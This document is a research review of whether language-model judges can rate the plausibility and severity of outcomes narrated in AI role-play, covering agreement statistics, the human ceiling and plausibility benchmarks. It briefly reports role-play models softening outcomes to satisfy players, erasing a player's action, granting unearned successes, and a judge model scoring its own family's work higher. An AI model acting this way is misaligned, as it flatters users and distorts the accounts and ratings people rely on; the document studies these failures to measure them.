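# Can language-model judges rate how plausible and how severe a narrated outcome is?

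## What does a judge model rate when it scores a narrated outcome?

A large language model can run an interactive story, much as a human game master runs a session of *Dungeons & Dragons* by describing the world and deciding what each action leads to. On each turn, the player types what a character does and the model writes what happens next. A role-play model is a language model used this way. A narrated outcome is the result the model writes for a character's action or situation.

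*Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences* (Jørgensen, Tharmabalan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game of this kind called ChatRPG. When a character does something dangerous, the narrator model can call a small program that inflicts an injury, and the model must choose whether the injury's level is low, medium, high or extraordinary. If it keeps choosing "low" where "high" would fit, characters are hurt less than the story's events warrant.

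Softening is the tendency to narrate outcomes that are, on average, milder than the situation makes plausible. *PAYADOR* (2025) gives some support to the suspicion that language models do this. It reports that they are biased towards satisfying the player's expectations, even when that means changing the story world without good reason. Softening spoils a game in which danger is supposed to have consequences, and it matters more when someone uses a story to rehearse a real decision.

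People can check a few dozen scenes by reading them. For thousands of scenes, researchers usually turn to a second language model, the judge model, which scores or compares text that another model or a person wrote. *PingPong* (2024) has a typical arrangement, with one model playing a character, another playing the user, and further models scoring the conversation. A judge model works from a rubric, the written instructions and scale levels for the rating. (The word "judge" has another use in this field. In *CriticaLLM* (2026), a system for running tabletop games, the judge is a referee inside the game that rejects players' illegal moves. It does not evaluate the narrator.)

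*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) defines two rating formats. In pointwise rating, the judge model scores each text independently, for example by rating the severity of an ending from 1 to 5. In pairwise rating, it compares two texts and chooses one, such as the worse of two endings. A pairwise verdict ranks the texts but doesn't measure how far apart they are. Pairwise verdicts can show that one role-play model narrates gentler endings than another, but not how much either model softens its endings. Measuring that requires pointwise scores or some other way of tying the verdicts to a scale.

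### Plausibility

In a realistic story, a character with no equipment might jump from a ten-metre roof onto concrete. The role-play model could have her walk away unhurt, break an ankle, spend a long time in hospital, or die.

The plausibility of each ending is how well it fits what one would expect to follow, given the situation and the rules of the story's world. Psycholinguists use a similar idea. In *STRIVE*, Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2026) define event plausibility as how well a whole described situation fits what people know about such events and about the world. A plausible event need not be typical. In *A Dataset for Physical and Abstract Plausibility and Sources of Human Disagreement*, Eichel and Schulte im Walde (2024) count eating a strawberry and, to a lesser degree, eating a pebble as plausible, and eating a skyscraper as implausible. Likewise, a broken ankle can be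 a plausible result of the jump without being the most common one.

Plausibility ratings differ from probabilities because they don't have to add up to a fixed total. If death becomes more probable, the other possible endings must together become less probable, but a rater can give three incompatible endings the same high plausibility score without contradiction. Baghel and colleagues use test sentences in which different people catch a soccer ball with their hands on a soccer field. The intended order of plausibility runs from a goalie through a referee and a hockey player to a ballerina, but they say it should not be read as calibrated probabilities. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) uses a five-level scale on which "plausible" is one level below "likely".

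Frequency in text is also a poor guide to plausibility. Eichel and Schulte im Walde note that writers are much more likely to mention a human dying than a human breathing, though breathing is at least as plausible. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), a thesis, likewise ties plausibility to what is likely in the world, not in text. This is a practical concern for a judge model because it learned about falls from text, much of it fiction in which heroes survive them unhurt.

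An outcome is coherent if it contradicts nothing the story has already established, but a coherent outcome can still be implausible. The unhurt landing breaks no established fact about the character or the building, so it could earn full marks for coherence while being close to incredible. *GlobeBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict how a software environment will respond to an action, uses separate scores for consistency with everything so far and for whether the predicted result is correct. Its human annotators and its judge model share this rubric.

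An incoherent outcome can also look mild. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) gives an example set in *From Russia with Love*. The player sends a message announcing that direct action is now authorised, and the narrator replies that the player deletes the unsent message and puts the phone back in a pocket. Nothing in the story prevents the message from going out. A severity score for that reply would be low because nothing harmful happens in it, even though the narrator has erased an action that should have had consequences.

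Surprise is harder to separate from plausibility, because linguists often describe plausibility as the absence of surprise in a given context. But a good twist in fiction surprises the reader and still makes sense afterwards. If an earlier chapter put a van full of mattresses under the roof, the unhurt landing might be both unexpected and entirely plausible. Surprise also depends on who is reading and how. In *NARRA-Gym for Evaluating Interactive Narrative Agents* (2026), people rated interactive stories as more surprising than judge models did. The paper's proposed explanation is that players feel a turn of events more strongly because they helped bring it about, while the judge model has only the transcript. A low surprise score from a judge model is therefore weak evidence that an outcome was plausible.

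All of this depends on the story's world and genre. Players of ChatRPG choose a setting, such as fantasy, mystery or post-apocalyptic, and the story has to match it. If a superhero jumps ten metres down onto concrete, death would be the implausible outcome. Some worlds also have written rules. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) compares models with human experts on whether an action in that horror game requires a skill check, normally a dice roll. Jumping is one of the skills tested. A model commits a "False Pass" when it grants success without a required check, for instance because the player described the action eloquently. The jump could succeed under these rules, but the narrator has to allow for the chance of failure.

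The question "how plausible is it that she walks away?" therefore has an answer only if the judge model is given the genre and the physical details. The thesis on coreference notes that the plausibility of a general event does not carry over to more specific versions of it. People do jump off roofs and walk away, but that does not make it plausible that someone would walk away from a ten-metre jump onto concrete.

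### Severity

Severity is how bad an outcome is for those it affects, regardless of how likely it was or who was to blame. A death is equally severe whether it was a freak accident or nearly certain. In *SafetyAnalyst*, Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) separated severity from likelihood when they questioned human annotators. They first asked whether a harm's likelihood label was reasonable, then asked about severity in a question that began "If the harmful effect did occur".

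A severity rating should also leave out blame. The broken ankle is equally severe whether the character jumped for a bet, fled a fire or was pushed from behind. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) offers a partial model for such a rubric. Its judge model rates the harm an AI response actually delivers on a 1–5 scale, regardless of the harm the request sought, so a refusal scores 1 even when the request is monstrous. Under the same rule, if a character plans a massacre but the gun jams, the outcome would have low severity. Intent is only one part of blame, so a rubric for stories would also have to separate severity from recklessness, negligence and bad luck.

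Severity is also independent of how graphic the writing is. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) explains two terms from narratology, the study of how narratives work: the *fabula* is the chronological sequence of events, and the *discourse* is the telling of them. Severity depends on the fabula, so "She did not get up again" is as severe as a page of blood and bone that reports the same death.

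The distinction matters in practice because operators often ask for restraint. Under one role specification in *RoleFUZZER* (2026), the model playing an antagonist must sustain menace through "implication, threat, and consequence" and avoid explicit graphic content. A model that follows this instruction well may describe a character's death in half a sentence. If the judge model mistakes a quiet description for a mild event, it will wrongly report that the outcome was softened.

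### The roof jump in numbers

Softening can be measured once severity and plausibility are rated separately. Below, each of the four endings of the roof scene has a severity from 1 to 5 and a plausibility weight. The weights are illustrative and not based on injury statistics. They add up to 1, so they can be used as probabilities, unlike raw plausibility ratings.

| Narrated outcome | Severity | Plausibility weight | Severity × weight |
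|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurt | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Broken ankle | 3 | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| Long hospital stay | 4 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| Death | 5 | 0.30 | 1.50 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 3.96 |

The sum of the last column, 3.96, is the expected severity, which is the average severity a fair narrator would reach over many tellings of this scene. The gap is the expected severity minus the severity of the outcome the model narrated. For the broken ankle, the gap is 3.96 − 3 = 0.96.

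That 0.96 is not enough to show that the narrator was unfair. A fair narrator would choose the broken ankle in 28 tellings out of 100, and the severity of a single telling typically differs from the average by about 0.87 (the standard deviation under these weights). Repeated tellings can provide stronger evidence. A fair narrator would produce ten tellings in which the character never suffers worse than a broken ankle only about six times in a million.

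Real softening is likely to be less blatant. Suppose the character escapes unhurt in 5% of a role-play model's tellings, breaks her ankle in 50%, goes to hospital in 35% and dies in 10%. The average severity is 3.45, which leaves a gap of 0.51. A reader who checked the scenes one at a time would find little to object to, because nearly all of them end plausibly. But over 100 tellings, chance moves a fair narrator's average by only about 0.09, so a gap of 0.51 is easy to detect. A real test would use many scenes, each with its own expected severity, and average the gaps.

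The test needs severity ratings to measure how bad each ending is and plausibility ratings to estimate how bad the endings should be on average. Severity ratings alone are not enough because low severity is often correct. A character who steps off a kerb should be fine, so a model that narrates many safe situations should have a low average. A plausibility rating alone would accept the broken ankle every time.

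It also needs plausibility in a form that can serve as weights, and confusing plausibility with probability distorts the result. Suppose a judge model rates plausibility from 1 to 5 and gives the unhurt landing a 2 and each of the other endings a 4, which are defensible ratings. Dividing each rating by their total of 14 turns them into weights, but it raises the unhurt landing's weight from 0.02 to 0.14. Expected severity drops to 3.57, and the gap for the broken ankle shrinks from 0.96 to 0.57, so the conversion alone removes about two fifths of the apparent softening.

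The severity scale has a smaller problem. Averaging its scores treats the step from a broken ankle to a long hospital stay as equal to the step from a long hospital stay to death. Few people would defend that as a moral claim, and it is best treated as a convention for summarizing scores.

### How direct the evidence is

No published study appears to have had judge models rate both the plausibility and the severity of role-play outcomes and compared their ratings with human ratings. The evidence on whether such ratings can be trusted is indirect and comes from related tasks, most of which involve only one of the two ratings and no story.

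Role-play benchmarks mostly measure qualities other than the severity of an outcome. *EvolvingWorld* (2026) has 20 metrics for characters and worlds, among them speaking style, motivation and the accuracy of location records, but none for severity. *RP-Bench*, a community leaderboard, covers qualities such as tone, engagement, respect for the player's agency and recurrent flaws in the prose. The *Call of Cthulhu* study comes closer, since wrongly granting a success is a kind of softening, but its verdicts are binary and don't measure how badly a failed jump should end.

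Li and colleagues come closest to testing both ratings. Their system decides whether a request to an AI model is safe to answer. For each request, a language model lists who might be affected if the AI complied, by what actions and with what effects. It labels each effect with a likelihood (low, medium or high) and a severity (minor, significant, substantial or major for harms). For each effect, a formula multiplies the weights for these labels by weights for the type of action and how soon the effect would occur, then adds up the results for all effects. This calculation is similar to the one for the roof jump.

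Li and colleagues also had 126 online workers check the labels. Depending on the model, the workers found the severity labels for harms reasonable 68% to 82% of the time and the likelihood labels 68% to 80% of the time. The figures for beneficial effects were lower for every model, at 57% to 68% for severity and 60% to 78% for likelihood.

These results are mildly encouraging but apply only partly to narrated outcomes. The models date from 2024. The effects were hypothetical results of answering a request, and the same model thought up the effects and labeled them, whereas a judge model has to assess an ending that another model wrote. More important, the workers saw each label before accepting or rejecting it. Someone who would have chosen "substantial" unprompted may well accept "significant", so the acceptance rates are probably higher than the agreement a study would find if people rated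 the effects from scratch.

The likelihood labels are also too coarse to measure softening. "Low" covers everything under a 30% chance, so even a model that applied the labels correctly would give the same label to the unhurt landing (2%) and the broken ankle (28%) in the roof scene.

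## How is agreement with human raters measured?

Studies that test a judge model usually have it score the same texts as a group of people, then summarize the agreement as a single number. The same model can look very good or very poor depending on which measure is used. Suppose people rate the severity of five narrated outcomes as 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, and the judge model rates them 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. The model's scores correlate perfectly with the human scores, but its rate of exact agreement is zero because every score is one point too low.

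In the formulas below, hᵢ is the human score for outcome i, jᵢ is the judge model's score, n is the number of outcomes, and a bar marks an average.

### Order and level

Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line:

r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(jᵢ − j̄) / √[Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(jᵢ − j̄)²]

Pearson's correlation (r) runs from −1 to 1. The formula subtracts each rater's own average, so scoring everything a point too low doesn't reduce a judge model's r. Spearman's correlation (ρ) applies the same formula to ranks, with tied scores sharing an average rank. Both are 1.00 in the example. Spearman's correlation suits severity better because it doesn't assume that the steps of the scale are equal.

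The mean signed error keeps what correlation throws away:

mean signed error = Σ(jᵢ − hᵢ) / n

This is the judge model's offset, and in the example it is −1. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports the correlation and offset for two small judge models. LLaMA-3-8B's scores had a correlation of 0.275 with the human ratings and were 23 points too high on average. Its average error regardless of direction was 28 points, so most of the error came from scoring too high. Qwen2.5-7B did somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.340 and an offset of about 10 points.

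Cohen's kappa counts exact matches and allows for those that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of outcomes with identical scores, and pₑ is the share expected to match if each rater's scores were shuffled at random among the outcomes. In the example, pₒ is 0 and pₑ is 0.20, so κ is −0.25, which is worse than chance.

Plain kappa treats a one-point disagreement the same as a four-point one, whereas quadratic-weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. It equals 1 − A/B, where A is the average of (jᵢ − hᵢ)² and B is the average squared difference over all possible pairings of a human score with a judge score. In the example, this is 1 − 1/3.08, or 0.68. A reader who saw only this fairly high value would not know that every judge score was too low.

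Krippendorff's alpha also compares observed disagreement with expected disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between scores for the same outcome, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two scores from the whole pool. Alpha can handle any number of raters and missing ratings, and the researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. Only the version for unordered categories is all-or-nothing, although *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel, 2024) describes alpha itself that way. In the example, alpha is 0.65 with squared differences and −0.18 with unordered categories.

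The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between outcomes. It has several versions, and papers do not always state which one they used. The consistency version ignores differences in raters' average levels, while the absolute-agreement version counts them as error:

ICC (consistency) = V(outcomes) / [V(outcomes) + V(residual)]

ICC (absolute agreement) = V(outcomes) / [V(outcomes) + V(raters) + V(residual)]

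V stands for variance. Both formulas give the reliability of a single rater. Dividing V(raters) and V(residual) by k gives the reliability of the average of a panel of k raters, which is higher than the single-rater value unless that value is already 1. A panel-average ICC can therefore be high even when individual raters agree poorly.

Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With q categories, and πₖ as the two raters' average use of category k:

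pₑ = Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ) / (q − 1)

| Statistic | Value in the example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson, Spearman | 1.00, 1.00 | Whether scores rise and fall together |
| Mean signed error | −1.00 | How far too high or low the scores are on average |
| Kappa, unweighted | −0.25 | Exact matches beyond chance |
| Kappa, quadratic-weighted | 0.68 | Closeness beyond chance, with large misses counting most |
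| Krippendorff's alpha, squared differences | 0.65 | The same, for any number of raters |
| ICC, consistency, single rater | 1.00 | Agreement after removing each rater's average level |
| ICC, absolute agreement, single rater | 0.72 | Agreement on the scores themselves |
| ICC, absolute agreement, average of two | 0.84 | Reliability of the two raters' average |
| Gwet's AC1 | −0.23 | Exact matches beyond chance, with a different estimate of chance |

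Correlation and the consistency ICC are the relevant measures of agreement for ranking role-play models by how severe their outcomes are. A constant offset between the judge and the human raters doesn't change the ranking, because it moves every model's average by the same amount. An offset that differs between models can change the ranking, so it is worth checking whether the offset is the same for every model. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 scored work that people had produced with the help of various chatbots. On a 1–5 scale, GPT-5 rated the work 0.33 points higher than the human raters did when the helper was a GPT model, and 0.15 points higher when it was a Claude model. The difference of 0.18 could be chance (p = 0.07), but if it is real it could reverse a close ranking.

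A claim that outcomes are too mild depends mainly on the judge model's mean signed error, with the absolute-agreement ICC as supporting evidence. In the roof-jump example, a fair narrator's endings have an average severity of 3.96. A judge model that scores one point too low would give an average of about 3, which is about 1 below the expected severity based on human ratings. That gap is almost twice the gap for the role-play model that did soften its endings. The error cancels out if the same judge model also rates the possible endings used to calculate the expected severity, provided its offset is constant across the scale.

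Published studies often report only correlation. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, collected 13 studies in which correlations between judge models and experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, and it advises reading correlation separately from agreement on labels. A judge model could rate every case one level too low and still have a correlation of 0.94 with experts.

### When severe outcomes are rare

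Most scenes in most stories end without a death or serious injury, which makes kappa hard to interpret. In the made-up cases below, a judge model classifies 1,000 outcomes as severe or not severe, and human ratings serve as the reference.

| Case | Severe outcomes | Severe outcomes caught | False alarms | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe outcomes common | 500 | 470 | 30 | 94% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
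| Severe outcomes rare | 50 | 47 | 57 | 94% | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| Judge model never answers "severe" | 50 | 0 | 0 | 95% | 0.00 | 0.95 |

In both of the top two rows, the judge model correctly labels 94% of severe outcomes and 94% of the others. Kappa still falls from 0.88 to 0.58, because two raters who both answer "not severe" most of the time will often agree by chance, which leaves little room for agreement beyond chance. Researchers who test a good judge model on mostly harmless scenes could therefore reject it.

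AC1 is the usual remedy because it is less sensitive to how common each category is. Chhun and colleagues used it when people checked a judge model's explanations for errors. AC1 was 0.97 for poor syntax, which affected 2% of the explanations, and 0.60 for unsubstantiated claims, which affected 31%.

But AC1 can be misleading in a test for softening. In the bottom row of the table, a judge model that misses every severe outcome has the highest AC1 of the three, while its kappa is correctly zero. No single coefficient is reliable on its own, so a study should also report the share of severe outcomes that the judge model caught, and its sample needs enough severe outcomes to estimate that share.

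Correlations also fall when nearly all scores are alike. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), both the judge model and the human experts scored close to the top of the scale, leaving little variation to rank. A low correlation may then reflect a narrow range of texts more than a poor judge model.

### The human ceiling

A judge model's agreement with human raters means little unless it is compared with the human ceiling, which is the level of agreement that human raters reach with one another. For example, a correlation of 0.3 between a judge model and human raters sounds low, but it may be as good as anyone could do if people also correlate with one another at 0.3.

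A judge model's agreement with people should be measured in the same way as people's agreement with each other, but often it isn't. Morabito and colleagues asked three members of their lab to rate 54 submissions for each of three tasks: recreating an image, writing a message to a recruiter and inventing funny acronyms. Pairs of raters correlated at 0.39, 0.28 and 0.23 on average, whereas the judge model correlated with the average of all three raters at 0.58, 0.17 and 0.16. The means across the tasks were 0.298 for people and 0.301 for the judge model, and the paper concludes that the model agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other.

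However, the human figures compare one person with another, while the judge model's figures compare it with an average of three people. An average is less noisy than a single rating and therefore easier to agree with. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters whose typical pairwise correlation is r:

Rₖ = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) explains that even a flawless judge model can be expected to reach a correlation of at most √Rₖ with the panel's average rating. One more person who rates as well as the panel's members should reach about √r × √Rₖ. The table applies these formulas to the three tasks. The results are approximate because the formulas assume Pearson correlations and the study used Spearman's.

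| Task | Two people | One more person against the average of three | Flawless judge model against the average of three | Actual judge model against the average of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Message | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| Acronyms | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.16 |

On this fairer comparison, the judge model did slightly better than another person would on the images but less than half as well on the two writing tasks, a difference the overall means did not show. However, with only 54 submissions, a correlation of 0.17 has a 95% interval from about −0.10 to 0.42, so the judge model may have done as well as a person after all.

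*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* has the same mismatch. It compares a judge model with the average of 16 experts, but its human benchmark is the mean correlation between pairs of experts, 0.158, which it reports the judge model clearly beat. By the formulas above, a seventeenth expert would be expected to correlate at about 0.34 with that average, so 0.34 is the right benchmark for the judge model.

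*Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), which concerns stories, has a better-matched benchmark. Averaged across four narrative criteria, Gemini-3-Flash's ratings correlated at 0.44 with the median of three people's ratings, while one person's ratings correlated at 0.40 with the median of the other two. Adjusting for the difference in panel size would raise the human figure to roughly 0.44, matching the model's. Two smaller models built for evaluation reached only 0.25 and 0.30. Gemini-3-Flash's result is encouraging for judge models that read narrative, although none of the four criteria was severity.

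Agreement among judge models cannot replace the human ceiling, which is how well human raters agree with one another. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three judge models scoring the comprehensiveness of legal reasoning agreed with one another far more than three people did (alpha of 0.41 versus 0.09). Yet each model's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33), so the models shared a standard that differed from the human one.

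The ceiling also depends on which humans take part. Narayanan used 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated. The largest judge model correlated with the experts' average at 0.43 to 0.61, depending on the quality rated, and with the crowdworkers' average at 0.03 to 0.07. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so carelessness doesn't explain the model's low correlation with them. The experts' average predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge model did. Making the judge model 64 times larger raised its agreement with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55 but barely changed its agreement with the crowdworkers.

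The two groups followed different procedures, and the experts saw one another's scores before their final round, so the cause of the split is unknown. A similar split could still occur in studies of narrated outcomes. Emergency doctors and fantasy players, for example, might each rate a ten-metre fall consistently but disagree with each other, so a study that reports "agreement with humans" should describe its raters.

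### The alternative annotator test

Even with a proper ceiling, someone has to decide how close to it is close enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn that decision into a statistical test, which Baghel and colleagues cite in their work on event plausibility. It checks whether the judge model represents a group of raters at least as well as a member of the group does. For severity scores it works as follows:

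1. At least three people and the judge model rate the same outcomes. Between 50 and 100 outcomes are usually enough.
2. Set one person aside. For each outcome, measure how far the judge model's score is from the scores of the remaining people, using the root mean squared difference, and do the same for the person set aside. Suppose three people rate an ending 3, 4 and 5 and the judge model gives it a 4. With the first person set aside, the judge model is 0 and 1 points from the others, and the first person is 1 and 2 points from them. The judge model wins this outcome.
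3. Calculate the share of outcomes on which the judge model was at least as close as the person, and the share on which the person was at least as close as the judge model. Ties count towards both shares.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge model's share is significantly greater than the person's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects how much cheaper the judge model is. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
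5. Repeat for each person, and correct the results for the number of tests.
6. Calculate the winning rate, the share of people whom the judge model beat. It passes if the rate is at least 0.5.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On nine datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method, but success varied greatly between tasks and even between different qualities of the same text.

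Skewed ratings can produce a misleading pass. In one dataset, people gave summaries the top score for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral-v3 passed on consistency, apparently because it also gave the top score nearly every time, although its correlation with people across the dataset was just 0.12. A judge model that calls almost everything mild could pass the same way on a set of mostly harmless scenes. Calderon and colleagues propose giving rarer scores more weight to counter this.

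The test can also miss a moderate offset, which matters more for softening. Suppose each person's scores scatter around an outcome's true severity with a standard deviation of one point, and the judge model always scores half a point below the true severity. With three people on the panel, the judge model would be closer to the remaining two than the person set aside would be about 61% of the time, so it would pass given enough outcomes. Yet half a point is about as large as the softening in the roof-jump example. The judge model passes because its scores vary less than any one person's, and it can pass without being right on average. Anyone who uses the test to support a claim about softening should also report the mean signed error.

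In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) remove the original test's requirement that the same people rate every item. Their version repeatedly draws a sample of items and three human ratings for each, replaces one of the three with the judge model's rating, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The judge model passes if the replacement increases disagreement by no more than about 10%, after allowing for sampling error. They tested 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings (35%) with step-by-step prompting, and in 95 (47%) with the best prompt for each pairing. The strongest model, Gemini-3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt.

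Every judge model failed the test on a dataset about loneliness, even though human agreement was 0.90. In simulations, judge models that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

### Averages and single texts

Judge models tend to appear to agree with human raters much more closely when researchers compare average scores rather than scores for individual texts. Chhun and colleagues had language models of the time rate 1,056 short stories on six criteria, including coherence and surprise. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Some versions also adjust for ties. When they averaged the scores for each story-writing system and ranked the systems, the best judge model reached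 0.70, close to the human figure of 0.73. On individual stories, it reached only 0.25.

Those models are now old, but newer studies show the same pattern. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), judge models and people rated individual stories by human writers. The highest τ between their ratings was 0.31, for elaboration, which is close to countable features such as length and detail. For surprise, it was 0.01. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) found that people agreed only modestly on individual chatbot responses, with ICCs of 0.18 to 0.43. After averaging over many responses for each of the 25 chatbots, human and judge scores correlated at 0.51. The same effect appeared among the three human annotators in the legal study, who hardly agreed on exact scores for comprehensiveness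 but all ranked the systems' three set-ups in the same order.

Averaging helps because random errors cancel. If a judge model's scores are off by about a point in random directions, its average over 100 outcomes will be off by only about 0.1. But averaging doesn't help if every score is a point too low, because the average will be a point too low as well. Systems are also easier to rank when they differ a lot. The best judge model in the study by Chhun and colleagues gave one weak story generator an average of 1.5 out of 5 and human writers 3.4. Two current role-play models that differ by a few tenths of a point in severity would be much harder to rank.

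A judge model with weak agreement on single texts may therefore still be good enough to compare role-play models over hundreds of scenes, if its offset is small or known. It would be poor at identifying which scenes a model softened.

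## Can judge models tell how plausible an outcome is?

The best judge models separate clearly plausible events from clearly implausible ones about as well as people do. They are much less accurate near the boundary, where many softened outcomes fall. Most of the direct evidence comes from single sentences. Studies of whole stories tend to measure something related to plausibility, such as what a word means in context or how surprising the plot is.

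### Single events

The first tests used sentence probability instead of asking models for ratings. A language model computes this probability by estimating how likely each word is given the words around it. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) gave five models pairs of sentences and counted how often the more plausible sentence had the higher probability. Some pairs contrasted a possible event with one that was usually impossible, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". Others contrasted a likely event with an unlikely one, such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny".

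Depending on the model, the possible event was assigned a higher probability than the impossible one in 93% to 98% of pairs, but the likely event was assigned a higher probability than the unlikely one in only 74% to 84%. Guessing would score 50%. Average human ratings favoured the right sentence in 100% of the possible-impossible pairs and 95% of the likely-unlikely pairs. The 100% is partly because Kauf and colleagues excluded participants who did not rate the possible events clearly higher than the impossible ones. Across individual sentences, probability correlated with human ratings at 0.59 on average for the possible-impossible pairs and only 0.17 for the likely-unlikely pairs.

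Softening mostly involves the second kind of contrast. A character who falls ten metres onto concrete and is unhurt has been very lucky, but this breaks no law of physics.

Those models were small by current standards, and larger ones did better on the unlikely events. Sentence probability also depends on many things other than plausibility, including how common the words are. A model might therefore have information about plausibility that its sentence probabilities obscure.

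*Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) looked inside language models for information about how plausible an event is. As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers. The researchers took pairs of sentences from different categories, such as a probable event (chilling a drink using ice) and an improbable one (chilling it using snow). They subtracted one sentence's numbers from the other's and averaged the differences over many pairs. The average defines a direction inside the model, and a new sentence's position along it indicates the sentence's category. They did the same for impossible events (chilling a drink using fire) and inconceivable ones (chilling it using yesterday).

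In models with at least two billion parameters, these directions sorted new pairs of sentences as well as sentence probability did, and sometimes far better. The distinction between improbable and impossible events appeared last as models grew larger and trained for longer. Pairs like the teacher and the laptop were easier than they looked, because Lepori and colleagues class a laptop buying a teacher as inconceivable, the category that models learned to separate first.

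Positions along the direction from probable to improbable correlated closely with people's ratings of how likely events were. The researchers also used positions along three directions to predict what share of people would call an event possible. The examples below come from Gemma-2-9B, a small open model.

| Someone is about to stay awake for... | People who called it possible | Prediction from internal directions | Prediction from sentence probability |
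|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The internal directions put the three events in the right order, while sentence probability barely distinguishes them. This is encouraging for judge models because it means even a small model represents degrees of plausibility. But the predictions came from a formula fitted to human answers, and a judge model has to turn what it represents into a written score without such a formula.

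### Four levels of plausibility

The most thorough test of written plausibility judgments is STRIVE (August 2026), in which Baghel and colleagues had models generate sets of four matched sentences and then judge them. The sentences in a set differ only in who performs the action. In one set, a fly fisherman, a park ranger, a scuba diver or a ballet dancer is fishing for trout with a rod in a river. These versions are meant to be clearly plausible, somewhat plausible, somewhat implausible and clearly implausible, in that order.

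Eight undergraduate researchers in psycholinguistics each rated all 120 sentences from 30 such sets. Their average ratings for the four levels were 1.21, 1.89, 2.58 and 3.86, on a scale from 1 (clearly plausible) to 4 (clearly implausible). The raters could therefore tell each level from its neighbours, although they disagreed most about the somewhat implausible sentences.

Baghel and colleagues then applied a variant of the alternative annotator test to six judge models. They averaged Cohen's kappa over all 28 pairs of human raters, and over each judge model's pairings with the eight human raters. A judge model passed if its average was, with 95% confidence, no more than 0.05 below the human average. Here plain kappa shows agreement on the exact level, and weighted kappa mostly shows agreement on the order. Passes are in bold in the table.

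| Judge model | Plain kappa, without reasoning | Plain kappa, with reasoning | Weighted kappa, without reasoning | Weighted kappa, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.488 | **0.540** | **0.797** | **0.825** |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | **0.528** | 0.521 | **0.815** | **0.822** |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.477 | 0.506 | 0.775 | **0.805** |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.511 | 0.516 | **0.799** | **0.811** |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.510 | not tested | 0.785 | not tested |
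| Qwen3-4B | 0.439 | 0.455 | 0.735 | 0.763 |
| Human raters with one another | 0.529 | | 0.806 | |

Only GPT-5.1 with reasoning and Sonnet 4.6 without it passed on exact levels. Sonnet's results with and without reasoning differ by less than 0.01 and fall on either side of the threshold, so its pass is weak evidence about whether reasoning helps. Reasoning raised agreement in the other nine comparisons. Four of the five models tested with reasoning passed on order, which suggests that ranking events by plausibility is much easier than assigning each one the right level.

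Scores differ greatly between levels, which the overall scores don't show. The next table gives the number of sentences, out of 30 at each level, that each of three methods got right. The third method ranks the four people in a set by the probability a language model assigns to each of them as the one performing the action, and involves no judging.

| Level | Example | GPT-5.1 with reasoning (best judge) | Qwen3-4B (weakest judge) | Best probability method |
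|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly plausible | fly fisherman | 28 | 27 | 18 |
| Somewhat plausible | park ranger | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Somewhat implausible | scuba diver | 17 | 7 | 12 |
| Clearly implausible | ballet dancer | 28 | 28 | 19 |

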